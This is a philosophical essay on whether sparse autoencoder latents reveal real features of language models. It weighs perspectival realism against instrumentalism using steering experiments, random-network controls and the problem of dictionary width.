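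An SAE trained on the later layers, with requests for many different animals, would probably learn latents for giraffes, elephants and the rest. A wider SAE might learn one for fat giraffes. The sparsity penalty favours a single giraffe latent over a separate latent for each of the fifty numbers, just as it favours merging "dog" and "labrador", but the reduction in the penalty is much larger. If the numbers have perpendicular directions and are all 1 for a giraffe, the separate latents have a total activity of 50, while the giraffe latent has an activity of only $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1.

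The animal dictionary reconstructs activations as well as the other one, and is much sparser and easy to understand. It is also useful, since it lets a researcher tell which animal the network is about to draw. But the network doesn't compute with animals. If someone sets the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the later layers will draw a unicorn even if they have never drawn one, and no latent in the animal dictionary would lead anyone to expect that.

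Language models may be less prone to this than the drawing network, because they do many different things and only a few of them on any one input. The numbers for drawing an animal would be inactive while the model was parsing Latin or writing code, so they would be sparse over the whole of its text even if they were all active together during a drawing. An SAE of limited width also can't use a thousand latents for animals if it has to cover everything else, and it might keep the fifty numbers because they need fewer latents. The narrower dictionary would then be closer to the network's own computation, and a wider one, with latents to spare, would replace the numbers with animals. Smith's coloured shapes raise the same difficulty for the realist.

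The giraffe latents at least sort inputs into kinds. In Gao's extreme case, where each data point has its own latent, even that disappears. For each non-zero activation $\mathbf{x}_i$ in a data set, let the dictionary contain a latent with the direction $\mathbf{x}_i / \lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert$, active on that data point alone and with the strength $\lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert$. Leaving out the decoder's offset, the reconstruction is

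$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i = \lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert \cdot \frac{\mathbf{x}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_i \rVert} = \mathbf{x}_i$$

The error is zero with only one latent active on each input, and neither score can improve without making the other worse. The recipe works for any list of non-zero vectors, including random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence about what a network represents.

Researchers can expose a memorised copy by testing it on fresh text. The same test wouldn't expose the giraffe latent, because new requests for giraffes produce much the same fifty numbers. One latent per item may also be the right description in some places. If a network has memorised the birth dates of celebrities, there is no broader rule for the dictionary to miss.

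Networks with random weights provide an actual case of success without truth. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to them in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A transformer is the usual design for a language model, and a randomly initialised one has not yet learned anything from text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* as a warning about automated interpretability scores. For such a score, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score measures how good the predictions are, and it can be high even when the structure behind it is random.

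A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time it appears, and the words in a text follow patterns of their own. An SAE can pick up these patterns whether or not the network has learned to use them.

It is less clear how far the resemblance to trained networks goes. In an earlier, informal test, researchers randomised the weights of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and got dictionaries that looked much worse than those for the trained version. The most interesting latents responded to a single word, such as "man", and most of the others had no obvious pattern. When the researchers randomised everything except the model's table of initial token vectors, they found latents for closely related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

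This shows only that a latent can have a fitting description without being evidence of anything the network learned, not that the latents of trained networks are spurious. Joshi and colleagues point to an older example from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent responses to pictures of people, which vanished once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

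### Whether steering shows that latents are real

A random network's latent for "man" can't have a sensible effect on the output, because the output is noise. Latents in trained networks often do have sensible effects, so the realist can reply that latents are causes in the network as well as predictors of its activity. Ian Hacking made a similar argument about physics in the 1980s. He held that experimenters may doubt every theory of the electron and still have good reason to believe in electrons, because they use electrons to produce effects in other things.

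Researchers test a latent's effects in two main ways. In steering, they raise or lower its activity while the network runs and look at how the output changes. In ablation, they set it to zero, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic script latent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried steering on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using published dictionaries with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers.

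Some of their latents behaved as a realist would hope. One in layer 18 responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model describes a margarita, but with a steering coefficient of 2 it describes coffee. (The coefficient sets the strength of the change, and 0 leaves the model unchanged.) At −2, the model no longer mentions coffee when answering a prompt that normally elicits it. Steering also worked with more abstract latents. One for regret and mourning turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one at a coefficient of 10, and one for phrases like "would have" filled an account of photosynthesis with conditionals at 15.

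Other latents had unpredictable effects. A latent for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and tennis appeared only at 2. One for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to break down. Another, described as "references to pigeons and airborne topics", changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.

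These are selected examples, each a short sampled text, and they don't provide success rates. Almost any disturbance can change which sport a model names first, so the switch to soccer means little without a comparison with random directions of the same size.

The coffin example in the paper's title is more informative. A latent in layer 29 has the automatic description "references to coffee", but it is also active on the beginning of "coffin". Ronge and colleagues steered it to −20 and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered one avoided the word and used related ones such as "casket". The latent's effect matched its activity, but its description was wrong. It seems to track the spelling "coff". Ronge and colleagues reasonably count this against the claim that SAEs extract human concepts.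 The experiment also corrected an interpretation that had seemed successful, which is what a realist needs experiments to be able to do.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two larger studies that compare SAEs with other methods. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well methods steer Gemma 2 2B toward 500 concepts and detect those concepts in text. A language model judges whether each steered answer is fluent, fits the prompt and contains the concept. Prompting the model to mention the concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than steering with an SAE latent. Four simpler methods also beat the SAE at detection. Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 tasks with Gemma 2 9B, and classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the activations directly.

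After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. But the question is still open. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* is a response to AxBench.

The benchmarks measure usefulness, so they are not evidence against realism. A true description is often less useful for a task than a tool built for it. A prompt draws on everything the model has learned about following instructions, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of one concept has an advantage over a dictionary trained without labels. The results are a bigger problem for instrumentalists, whose only reason to keep a dictionary is its usefulness and who now have a reason to drop it for many tasks.

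Even reliable steering establishes only what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". In their example of refusal, observation can show that some activity accompanies a model's refusals, and an intervention can show that changing the activity changes how often the model refuses. Neither shows that the model normally uses that activity to decide whether to refuse. The steering direction might mix several concepts, other directions might work equally well, or the intervention might take a route that the model never uses by itself.

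Joshi and colleagues suspect that researchers often claim more than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

In the drawing network, raising the giraffe latent produces a giraffe because the latent's direction moves all fifty numbers towards their values for a giraffe. Setting the latent to zero when someone requests a giraffe removes the giraffe. The latent therefore passes both tests, even though the network computes with the fifty numbers. To discover that it computes this way, a researcher would have to change parts of the direction separately, for instance by changing only the tail's number and checking whether only the tail changes.

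Experiments can also show that a property easily read from a network has little influence on the network's behavior. A simple classifier can tell parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, with over 97% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues recount that when Elazar and colleagues removed the information such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. The classifier succeeds by an instrumentalist's standards, but the claim that BERT relies on that information is probably false.

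Morrison's charge can therefore be read in two ways. The first is that the realist's extra claim has no content, which is wrong for features because the claim can be false even when the feature is still useful. The second is that the claim has content but no evidence to support it, and whether this is right varies from latent to latent. Reconstruction, sparsity and a fitting description are not enough evidence for the claim. Steering a latent as a whole is not enough either, because it doesn't show whether the network uses the latent as a unit.

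### Possible features, and features known by touch

Massimi answers Morrison by dropping the assumption that perspectival models have to match an actual state of affairs. She argues that their main purpose is to explore what is possible and rule some possibilities out, as physicists at CERN do when they model particles that might not exist. This still serves realism because it narrows down what might be real, and having a variety of seemingly incompatible models helps with this. Latents could also serve as a list of properties that a network might represent, which researchers then test. This is a sensible way to use a dictionary, but it doesn't save perspectival realism about features, because knowledge requires learning which features a network has, and an instrumentalist can also welcome a dictionary as a source of hypotheses. Once researchers have run the tests, the reason to believe in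 a feature comes from the tests rather than the dictionary.

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher who has written widely on neuroscience, compares scientific knowledge to touch rather than vision and calls her position haptic realism. People learn an object's shape by pressing it and moving their hands over it, so what they learn comes from the contact. On her account, models come from interaction between scientists and the things they study, and nobody can remove the scientists' contribution to get a picture of the thing by itself. A model's usefulness should then not count against realism about it, because people come to know the world through practical dealings with it.

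Joshi and colleagues defend a related idea, taken from James Gibson's psychology of perception, that what people can discover about a network depends on how they can interact with it. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look alike and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. They therefore ask whether a set of latents preserves the distinctions that the available interventions can bring out, rather than whether it recovers the one true list of variables.

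The example of the iron filings fits a simpler realism than Chirimuuta's, because a filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet near it. If features are like that, Independence holds, and an ordinary realist can accept them as facts about how the network would respond to changes. If interacting with the network instead helps to make a feature what it is, the network would lack the feature when nobody was studying it, and Independence fails.

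Touch is also a poor comparison for dictionary width. Steering a network is a little like touching it, but an SAE learns from recorded activations, so doubling its width involves no new contact with the network.

### What practice can do without

Most decisions about dictionaries don't depend on the dispute between realists and instrumentalists. A researcher can choose a dictionary's width to suit the task, as Leask and colleagues advise. Software testers similarly divide the possible inputs into classes within which they expect the program to behave the same way, and they test a few inputs from each. They don't assume that the program contains a variable for every class. Latents for individual animals would work quite well for someone testing the drawing network, as long as the network did behave the same way on all the inputs in each class.

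Ronge and colleagues compare the situation with medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on evidence about patients rather than a complete account of how the drugs work. For safety purposes, they argue, researchers should ask less about what a latent represents and more about what happens when someone changes it, and how reliably. They cite a finding by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic that a quick estimate of a latent's influence on the output agreed with the results of ablation much more closely than the latent's activity did. So the texts that activate a latent, which are the usual basis for its description, may be a poor guide to what the latent does.

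In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues made a similar case for pragmatic interpretability. They proposed that researchers pick test tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is informative only if the method has found something that also holds outside it. They mention that classifiers built on SAE latents fail when the kind of text changes.

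The instrumentalist can answer that regulators don't stop at one trial either, and that researchers should test under varied conditions and rely on the results. This is a fair answer for uses that resemble the tests, but it is less satisfactory when people want to know how a network will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

Whether a useful dictionary has to be accurate about the network depends on the task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are at their best when researchers don't know in advance which concepts they are looking for. One of their examples is finding out what distinguishes news headlines that attract readers. A latent can help with this even if it corresponds to nothing that the network represents, because the researcher wants to learn about headlines. Another example is finding out which concepts a language model uses when it adds two numbers. Here the researcher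 wants to discover what the network represents, so a latent that corresponds to nothing in it is useless, however well it scores otherwise. For tasks of this kind, choosing the most useful dictionary means choosing the most accurate one.

A more careful instrumentalist might follow Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. On this view, scientists can accept a theory because it agrees with everything observable, without believing in the unobservable things it names. Joshi and colleagues describe a version for SAEs, in which researchers use latents for prediction and control and make no claim about the model's real concepts.

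The view is harder to apply to networks than to physics, where empiricists are cautious about things like quarks. Anyone with access to a network can inspect every weight and activation and see the result of any intervention. Ronge and colleagues adopt Timo Freiesleben's definition that a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if changing it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Both conditions concern things researchers can observe. If the definition is right, an empiricist who accepts all the facts about a latent's activity and effects has nothing left to be cautious about.

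The definition may be too broad, since the giraffe latent appears to satisfy it. But a stricter definition would presumably add conditions about how the network responds when someone changes parts of the latent's direction, and those responses are observable too.

### What a realist should expect

An instrumentalist can accept any experimental result once someone has obtained it. A realist about a latent should be willing to say beforehand how certain experiments will turn out. If the latent corresponds to a feature, then:

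- It should keep its meaning and its effects on kinds of text that had no part in training or choosing the dictionary. The failure of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text counts against this for many latents.
- Its description, its activity and its effects should agree. They do for the coffee latent in layer 18, and for the one in layer 29 after a change of description, but not for the pigeon latent.
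- Changes to several features should combine in a sensible way, as changes to size and tail would in the drawing network. According to Joshi and colleagues, edits to a model's stored facts do not combine reliably, while some other changes to its weights simply add up. They treat the case of steering as open.
- It should do better than latents from a random network when researchers test its effects, and not only when they score its description.
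- It should help with unrelated tasks that involve the same property. Someone who thinks that latents are merely useful has no reason to expect that the best one for a first task will be any good for a second.

Realists also expect separately trained dictionaries to agree, which requires measurements of a different kind.

None of these expectations follows from instrumentalism, so results that confirm them favour the realist, although they can't refute someone who declines to predict anything. So far the results are good for a few closely studied latents, such as the one for Arabic script, and poor for others with equally convincing descriptions. They support belief in particular latents, whatever the width of the dictionary that contains them. A dictionary's overall scores add little to the case for any one of its latents, so a perspectival realist can't defend a choice of width by those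 scores alone.

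## The objection that it allows incompatible truths

This objection starts from Giere's statement that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". If this is true of SAE dictionaries, a researcher who trains an SAE of width 512 on one layer of a network can truly say that the layer has one base64 feature, and a researcher who trains one of width 4,096 on the same layer can truly say that it has three. Critics object that the two statements can't both be true, and that anyone who accepts both has given up the idea that there is a fact about the network for them to describe.

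Instrumentalists can avoid this objection by calling neither statement true. Perspectival realists can't, because they claim that dictionaries give knowledge of what the network represents.

### Two readings of Giere's claim

In *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, Chakravartty (2010) begins with uncontroversial perspectives. The Mercator map shows the shapes of the land masses fairly well and their relative sizes badly, while the Peters map does the reverse. People can judge which map is better for shape and which for size because the land masses have shapes and sizes that don't depend on any map.

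Perspectivism becomes controversial when someone adds that facts of a special kind are all that people can know. Chakravartty calls a proposition a perspectival fact if it is true only relative to some perspective, and a non-perspectival fact if it is true across all perspectives. He then distinguishes two claims:

- P1. Scientists know only perspectival facts, because the non-perspectival ones are out of their reach.
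- P2. Scientists know only perspectival facts, because there are no non-perspectival ones.

On P1, the world may be a certain way, but nobody can know enough about it to decide between two perspectives. If the perspectives support incompatible claims, each claim counts as knowledge within its own perspective, and nobody could show either to be wrong. Chakravartty calls this conceptual relativism. P2 adds relativism about the world itself, because it denies that there is anything further to know. Physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain how it flows, and as separate particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it. On P2, water would really be both. Chakravartty calls such combinations "Frankenstein facts" and doubts that anyone can make sense of them.

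Giere may not have held either claim. He and Paul Teller, who held a similar view, told Chakravartty in correspondence that they preferred something like P1. Gensollen and Jiménez-Rolland (2021), in *Giere's Scientific Perspectivism as Carte Blanche Realism*, report that Giere recognised three versions of perspectivism. In the weakest, scientists do in fact make all their claims within some perspective. In the middle version, they have to, given human abilities and the nature of the world. The strongest is close to P2. Giere placed himself at the weak end, with some sympathy for the middle, and the weakest version implies neither P1 nor P2. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perspectival facts also play no part in Giere's account. Still, anyone who repeats his sentence about truth needs to explain what "relative to" means, and P1 and P2 are the obvious candidates.

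For dictionaries, P1 means that researchers can know which features a network has at width 512 or at width 4,096, but never which features it has independently of dictionary width. P2 means that the network has no features independently of dictionary width. Perspectival realism as defined by the five theses rejects both P1 and P2, because P1 contradicts Knowledge and P2 contradicts Independence. The critic has to show that people who accept Plurality are committed to P1 or P2 anyway.

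### Which claims about base64 conflict

Much of what people learn from two dictionaries is compatible. Chakravartty notes that witnesses promise to tell both the truth and the whole truth, and that someone can keep the first promise without keeping the second. Similarly, a researcher who reports only that a network represents base64 in general hasn't denied that it also represents the digits.

Chakravartty also explains how two different answers to one question can both be right. If someone asks why the American bank robber Willie Sutton robbed banks rather than shops, the answer is that banks had more money. If they ask why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, the answer may have to do with his childhood. Chakravartty thinks questions about what something is work the same way. If "What does the network represent here?" means "as opposed to English prose", the answer is base64, and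 if it means "as opposed to the letters in the same string", the answer is digits. The narrow dictionary has a latent that suits one of these questions, and the wide dictionary has one that suits the other.

Claims about the number of features are harder to reconcile. A network can't have exactly one base64 feature and exactly three if "feature" means the same thing in both claims. The word might mean something different in each, just as someone who counts countries and someone who counts provinces get different totals without disagreeing. But countries and provinces differ regardless of who is counting, so the realist would have to find a similar difference in the network. Some interpretability researchers suspect that certain properties vary continuously and that wider dictionaries merely divide them into more pieces. The number of features for those properties would then depend on where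 the divisions are made, like the number of colours in a rainbow.

Claims about whether a feature is indivisible, or atomic, can contradict each other. If a researcher with a narrow dictionary calls the base64 feature atomic and one with a wide dictionary says that it has parts, at most one of them is right. Calling a feature indivisible from a perspective can only mean that nobody working from that perspective has managed to divide it. Researchers also disagree about where to look for atomic features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a very wide dictionary would return the true features, whereas others suspect that the latents produced by splitting are composites of a few simpler ones. Perspectivism gives no reason to accept both of these rival theories.

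A last kind of claim concerns which unit accounts for a particular activation. Take an artificially simple layer, with three perpendicular directions $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, each of length 1. The activation is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u}$ for a base64 digit and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{v}$ for a base64 letter, and the two are equally common. A dictionary with two latents, one along each of these sums, reconstructs both activations perfectly. If the dictionary has only one latent, the best direction for it is $2\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. The share of the digit activation's squared length that this latent can recover is

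$$\frac{\big[(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u})\cdot(2\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})\big]^2}{\lVert \mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\;\lVert 2\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}\rVert^2} = \frac{3^2}{2\times 6} = 0.75$$

One researcher reports that a base64 latent accounts for 75% of the activation, and another reports that a digits latent accounts for all of it. Both reports are true as arithmetic, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. They conflict if "accounts for" is meant causally. The first researcher might mean that the network produced this activation because it had detected base64 in general, and the second that it did so because it had detected a base64 digit and nothing more general, but the reconstruction supports neither claim.

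Plurality is the view that each dictionary can give knowledge, even if some of its users' conclusions are false. It therefore doesn't require anyone to accept all of these claims together. The objection succeeds against people who call every conclusion true at its own width. Others still have to explain, for each conflict, which side is right or why neither is.

### What complete access settles

P1 is appealing in physics partly because the facts in question are hidden. We can inspect an atomic nucleus only through instruments and theories, so its real nature could conceivably stay out of reach. We can inspect all of a neural network's weights and activations, so P1 can't rest on hidden facts here.

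It might instead rest on the difficulty of analyzing a network. The rules of chess are public, but nobody knows whether White can always force a win. Someone who has all of a network's weights may likewise be unable to work out what follows from them. But this limit on calculation gives no reason to think that what people do work out is true only at one width.

P2 is implausible if it means that dictionaries help to create features. Training an SAE doesn't change the network's file, yet on that reading the network would gain two base64 features.

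On a more serious version of P2, someone could know every number in the network and there would still be no fact about its features. The simple layer above shows how this might happen. On one account it has three features, namely base64 in general along $\mathbf{g}$, digits along $\mathbf{u}$ and letters along $\mathbf{v}$. On another account it has two, base64 digits along $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{u}$ and base64 letters along $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{v}$, and these directions happen to have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Both accounts imply exactly the same activations, so recording more activations can't settle which account is right. An SAE's loss is lower for the account with two features, but only because of the sparsity penalty, as with Dorrell's dogs and labradors.

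The weights of the next layer are more informative. If a neuron there has weights along $\mathbf{g}$, it responds equally to base64 digits and base64 letters, so the network uses what they have in common. If every neuron that takes input from this part of the activation instead has weights along $\mathbf{u}$ or $\mathbf{v}$, the network distinguishes digits from letters and never uses what they have in common. Researchers can find out which is the case without training a dictionary. If representing a property requires using it in later computation, the weights settle whether this network represents base64 in general.

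A defender of the account with two features can still say that the neuron along $\mathbf{g}$ only adds up two special features and doesn't read a general one. The accounts then agree about every weight, every activation and the result of every intervention, so no experiment can decide between them, but a theory of representation might. On some theories, what an internal state represents depends partly on how it came about, and the history of a network's training is also independent of anyone's dictionary. If no such theory succeeds, there may be no answer to how many features this layer has.

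A realist can admit this and remain a realist. Geographers may be unable to say exactly how many hills there are in a range, even though the height of the ground at every point is a fact. Realists should therefore withdraw claims about how many features a network has or whether a feature is indivisible when nothing in the network could make those claims true, rather than accept two rival counts as both true.

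Gensollen and Jiménez-Rolland discuss a dilemma from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams argued that if different representations are all to be knowledge of one reality, people need a conception of that reality that explains how the representations are related. That conception is either empty, amounting to "whatever it is that these represent", or a definite picture, which critics can call one more representation. The second option is much less troubling than usual for neural networks, because the weights and activations give a definite description that was not derived from any dictionary. Together with the details of training, they also explain why each dictionary turned out as it did. But they describe the network in numbers, and the dispute is about properties such as being base64. Someone who asks which features all the dictionaries represent may therefore still be told only "whatever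 it is that these represent".

### Putting the perspective into the property

Another way to remove a contradiction is to treat the properties themselves as relational. Alex Rueger proposed this for models of fluids. Chakravartty quotes him as saying that, on such a model, "from this perspective, the system looks as if it has intrinsic property x". Water can't be both continuous and made of particles, but it can look continuous from one perspective and made of particles from another, and users of either model can accept both facts.

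Chakravartty develops the idea in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated or a strong enough electromagnetic field is present. It has a stable set of dispositions, and the circumstances determine which of them show, so nobody concludes that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Chemists can explain these dispositions by the molecules and bonds involved, but Chakravartty thinks we can know about a disposition without such an explanation. Physicists, for example, know how light behaves in different detectors whether or not they can fully explain why.

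The same move works easily for dictionaries. For example, a researcher who has only used width 512 can agree that an SAE of width 4,096, trained on this layer with this text, penalty and random seed, yields a latent for digits in base64. The width is part of that statement, so its truth doesn't depend on which width the researcher uses. It is a non-perspectival fact that people can know, which is enough to refute both P1 and P2.

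This consistency is too easy to achieve, however, because any procedure, even an arbitrary one, produces truths about what it outputs for a given network. A program could ignore whatever network it receives and print the word "giraffe". It would be true for everyone that the program yields "giraffe" for this network, and equally true for every other network. Someone could also pick directions at random and truly report which words each of them responds to. At the extreme, a wide enough SAE yields one latent for each data point.

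Salt is a better case because salt dissolves and sand doesn't, so the fact that salt dissolves tells us something about salt. Researchers can look for a similar contrast by keeping the procedure fixed and changing the network. If a latent for the word "man" also turns up when the weights are random, the tendency to produce it comes mainly from the text and the SAE. They can also keep the network fixed and change the procedure. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, a forum post, uses a toy example to argue that the sparsity penalty affects whether latents stand for single features or for combinations. Its author expects any setting of the penalty to be a compromise between getting latents that respond to one thing and avoiding latents that combine several. A statement about which latents an SAE yields can therefore be true but mostly about the SAE.

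Salt also differs from a network in that it meets water outside the laboratory. Its solubility helps explain what happens to it in the sea, but a network normally runs without an SAE, and its disposition to yield a particular latent explains nothing it does. The network's later layers are a closer equivalent of the water. How they respond when the activation changes along a given direction is also a disposition, and it is the same whichever dictionary suggested the direction. Someone given the directions of the digits and letters latents could confirm their different effects on the next token without training a wide dictionary. Chakravartty's argument therefore gives good support to realism about the network's responses, but very little to realism about latents.

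The relational reply also changes the subject. According to Reference, researchers who offer a latent as evidence of a base64 feature are talking about something that the network represents. The relativised statement is only about what happened when someone trained an SAE. To conclude from it that there is a feature, researchers need to infer that the network represents what the latent responds to, and the dispute is about when that inference is sound.

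### Perspectives on justification

Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, answers Chakravartty without making truth or properties relative. She agrees with him that non-perspectival facts make beliefs true or false, but she thinks that whether someone is justified in holding a belief depends on perspective. She borrows the idea from the epistemologist Ernest Sosa. A belief is "apt" if it comes from a source that usually delivers truths. To be justified, it also has to fit into the believer's perspective, a coherent body of beliefs that covers the object, the instruments and the believer's own senses and abilities.

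She thinks a reliable source isn't enough mainly because of a problem known as bootstrapping. Suppose physicists read a charge from an electrometer, believe the reading, and infer that the electrometer was correct. They do this many times and conclude that it is reliable. They have learned nothing about its reliability, because a faulty electrometer would pass the same test. They need to check the wiring and calibrate the meter by independent means.

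SAE researchers can make the same mistake. A researcher finds a latent that responds to base64, concludes that the network represents base64, and counts this as a success for the SAE. After a thousand such successes the SAE seems trustworthy, though many might also have occurred with a random network. Calibrating an SAE means testing it on cases where researchers already know the answer, as Wang and colleagues did with artificial data.

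Massimi's example of justification within a perspective is J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays in 1897. Thomson concluded that the rays consisted of negatively charged particles but that these were not electrons, which sounds contradictory today. Joseph Larmor and others had been using "electron" for an immaterial structure in the ether, and Thomson had evidence that his particles, which he called corpuscles, were material. Massimi says that he was justified in one sense, because his conclusion followed from his other beliefs and so fitted his perspective. In another sense he wasn't, because the belief about the ether came from a speculative theory rather than a reliable source. Physicists have since dropped that belief and are justified in rejecting his conclusion that the particles weren't electrons. They have kept what was true, including his measurement of the particles' mass-to-charge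 ratio. This account doesn't require the truth about whether the particles were electrons to differ between Thomson's perspective and ours.

This works well for the conflicting claims about base64. A researcher who has seen only the narrow dictionary may be justified in believing that the base64 feature is indivisible, and a colleague with the wide dictionary may be justified in denying it. At least one of them must be wrong. The perspectival realist can therefore allow that justified people disagree without accepting incompatible truths or giving up Independence.

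If this reply is right, width is no longer very important. On Massimi's account a perspective is a body of beliefs, and a dictionary's width affects it by supplying some of the evidence. A researcher who trains both dictionaries in the same week ends up with more evidence, but it would be odd to say that she occupies two perspectives. The beliefs that form her perspective are those she shares with most people who train SAEs, such as that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. Perhaps one of these beliefs will turn out to be mistaken, as belief in the ether was. If so, all dictionaries share the problem, whatever their width. Massimi's reply defends perspectivism about SAE research as a whole, but it gives little support to Plurality, which is about differences between widths.

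Potters argues in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation* that Massimi gives perspectives too small a role. She treats an experiment's reliability as a fact independent of perspective, and brings perspectives in only when scientists evaluate that reliability. Potters argues that perspectives also guide scientists when they design experiments and decide what will count as a measurement. His example, taken from the philosopher Uljana Feest, is the supposed "Mozart effect". Participants did better on three spatial tasks from an intelligence test after hearing a Mozart sonata than after relaxing music or silence. Other researchers used different tests and couldn't reproduce the result. The original team replied that the effect concerned only one kind of spatial ability, which the other tests hadn't isolated. Nobody could say which experiments were reliable, because there was no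 agreed account of what spatial reasoning is. The researchers made progress by spelling out and testing one another's hidden assumptions.

The study of features is closer to the Mozart effect case than to Thomson's. Researchers use "feature" for several different things, and until they choose one there may be no definite answer to whether SAEs detect features reliably. Massimi's reply depends on a fact about reliability that isn't yet available here. Psychologists studying the Mozart effect couldn't inspect the mechanism behind spatial reasoning, but interpretability researchers can inspect the whole network and mainly lack a definition of "feature".

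Potters also draws on Giere's discussion of instruments that disagree. Detectors that respond to different kinds of radiation unsurprisingly give different pictures of the same object. But suppose that two gamma-ray detectors cover the same range, and one registers a strong signal at 10 million electronvolts where the other registers almost nothing. Giere says that physicists would conclude that one is faulty and try to find the fault, proceeding as though nature has a single causal structure.

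Feature splitting is like the unpuzzling case, because people already expect it given the SAE's loss. Recombination is more like the two gamma-ray detectors. If two dictionaries disagree about whether the network stores colour and shape separately, a perspectival realist should suspect a fault and look for it. An instrumentalist who follows Leask and colleagues' advice to pick the width that suits the task has no such reason to look.

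### Whether the relativism that remains is harmless

Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, accepts that perspectival realism avoids relativism about truth, but thinks that it is still a relativism about justification. She counts a view as relativist in this sense if it includes three claims:

- Dependence: a belief is justified or unjustified only relative to some system or practice.
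- Plurality of systems: there is, has been or could be more than one such system.
- Non-neutral symmetry: nobody can rank the systems from a position outside all of them.

Ashton finds all three claims in Giere's work and believes that Massimi's later account includes them too. Massimi rejects the label. According to Ashton, Massimi has suggested in conversation that her view escapes the third claim because it can explain scientific progress.

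Ashton doesn't intend "relativist" as a criticism. Giere used "silly relativism" for the idea that every perspective is as good as any other. Ashton traces this idea to the further claim that all systems are equally correct, which she calls equal validity. She points out that equal validity is itself a ranking, with every system in the same place, and that it seems to need the outside position that relativists say nobody has. A consistent relativist should therefore reject it. People can still rank systems from within their own. Giere preferred the molecular account of water to the fluid account, because many small molecules can behave like a continuous fluid, whereas fluid mechanics can't explain diffusion. Some readers will complain that justification is then "merely" relative. Ashton answers that "merely" assumes a better, absolute kind of justification, which relativists deny exists.

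This relativism is harmless for dictionaries of different widths mainly because it hardly applies to them. Ashton's example of a principle that can vary between perspectives is that getting a certain result from a certain instrument under certain conditions justifies a certain belief. Researchers who use width 512 don't disagree about such principles with those who use width 4,096. They would all test a latent on fresh text, change its activity and check whether the effects match its description. These standards are neutral between widths, though they may not be neutral between SAE research and other ways of studying a network.

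The relativism would matter more if two groups disagreed about the standards. One might accept a latent as evidence of a feature once the latent's description predicts its activity, while the other insists on experiments that change parts of the latent's direction separately. Ashton's relativist can prefer one group's standards but can't say that the other group is wrong in an absolute sense. People who have to act on a claim about a network want to know which group is right, and it won't help them much to hear that each is justified by its own standards. The groups could often settle the matter by agreeing on predictions about the network and testing them. A relativist can welcome this, but it works because both groups already accept the results of such tests as evidence.

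### Whether "every width is valid" applies to itself

Anyone who says that knowledge depends on circumstances faces the question of whether that claim does too. Giere discussed this difficulty and accepted that his own perspectivism was perspectival and belonged within contemporary science. Ashton thinks that consistency requires accepting this, and that doing so is harmless once people stop expecting absolute justification.

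A corresponding difficulty arises for the claim that every dictionary width gives a valid view of the network. If the claim is true whatever width a researcher uses, at least one truth about dictionaries isn't relative to width. If it is true only relative to certain widths, a researcher using a different width can reject it without making a mistake.

Defenders should choose the first option. Researchers can learn that several widths are valid, if it is true, only by comparing several dictionaries against a standard, so the result need not depend on any one width. It can still depend on the standards of the field, as Ashton would say. But defenders who give this answer accept that researchers can know some things about how dictionaries relate to a network that hold at every width. Anyone who thinks that knowledge of features can't be independent of width in this way needs a separate argument.

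The word "every" must be dropped in any case, because some widths are plainly too narrow or too wide. The remaining claim is that dictionaries of several widths meet a reasonable standard and that none of them gives a complete list. This is an empirical claim, true or false for everyone. A dictionary that included every well-supported latent found at the other widths and omitted nothing the network uses would count against it.

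## The reply from consistency between dictionaries

Perspectival realism comes close to relativism if only the users of a dictionary can judge what they learn from it. Researchers working with a dictionary of another width then couldn't criticize their claims about a network's features. Defenders can reply that researchers with a wide dictionary can check a claim made with a narrow one, and that the claim counts as knowledge only if it passes.

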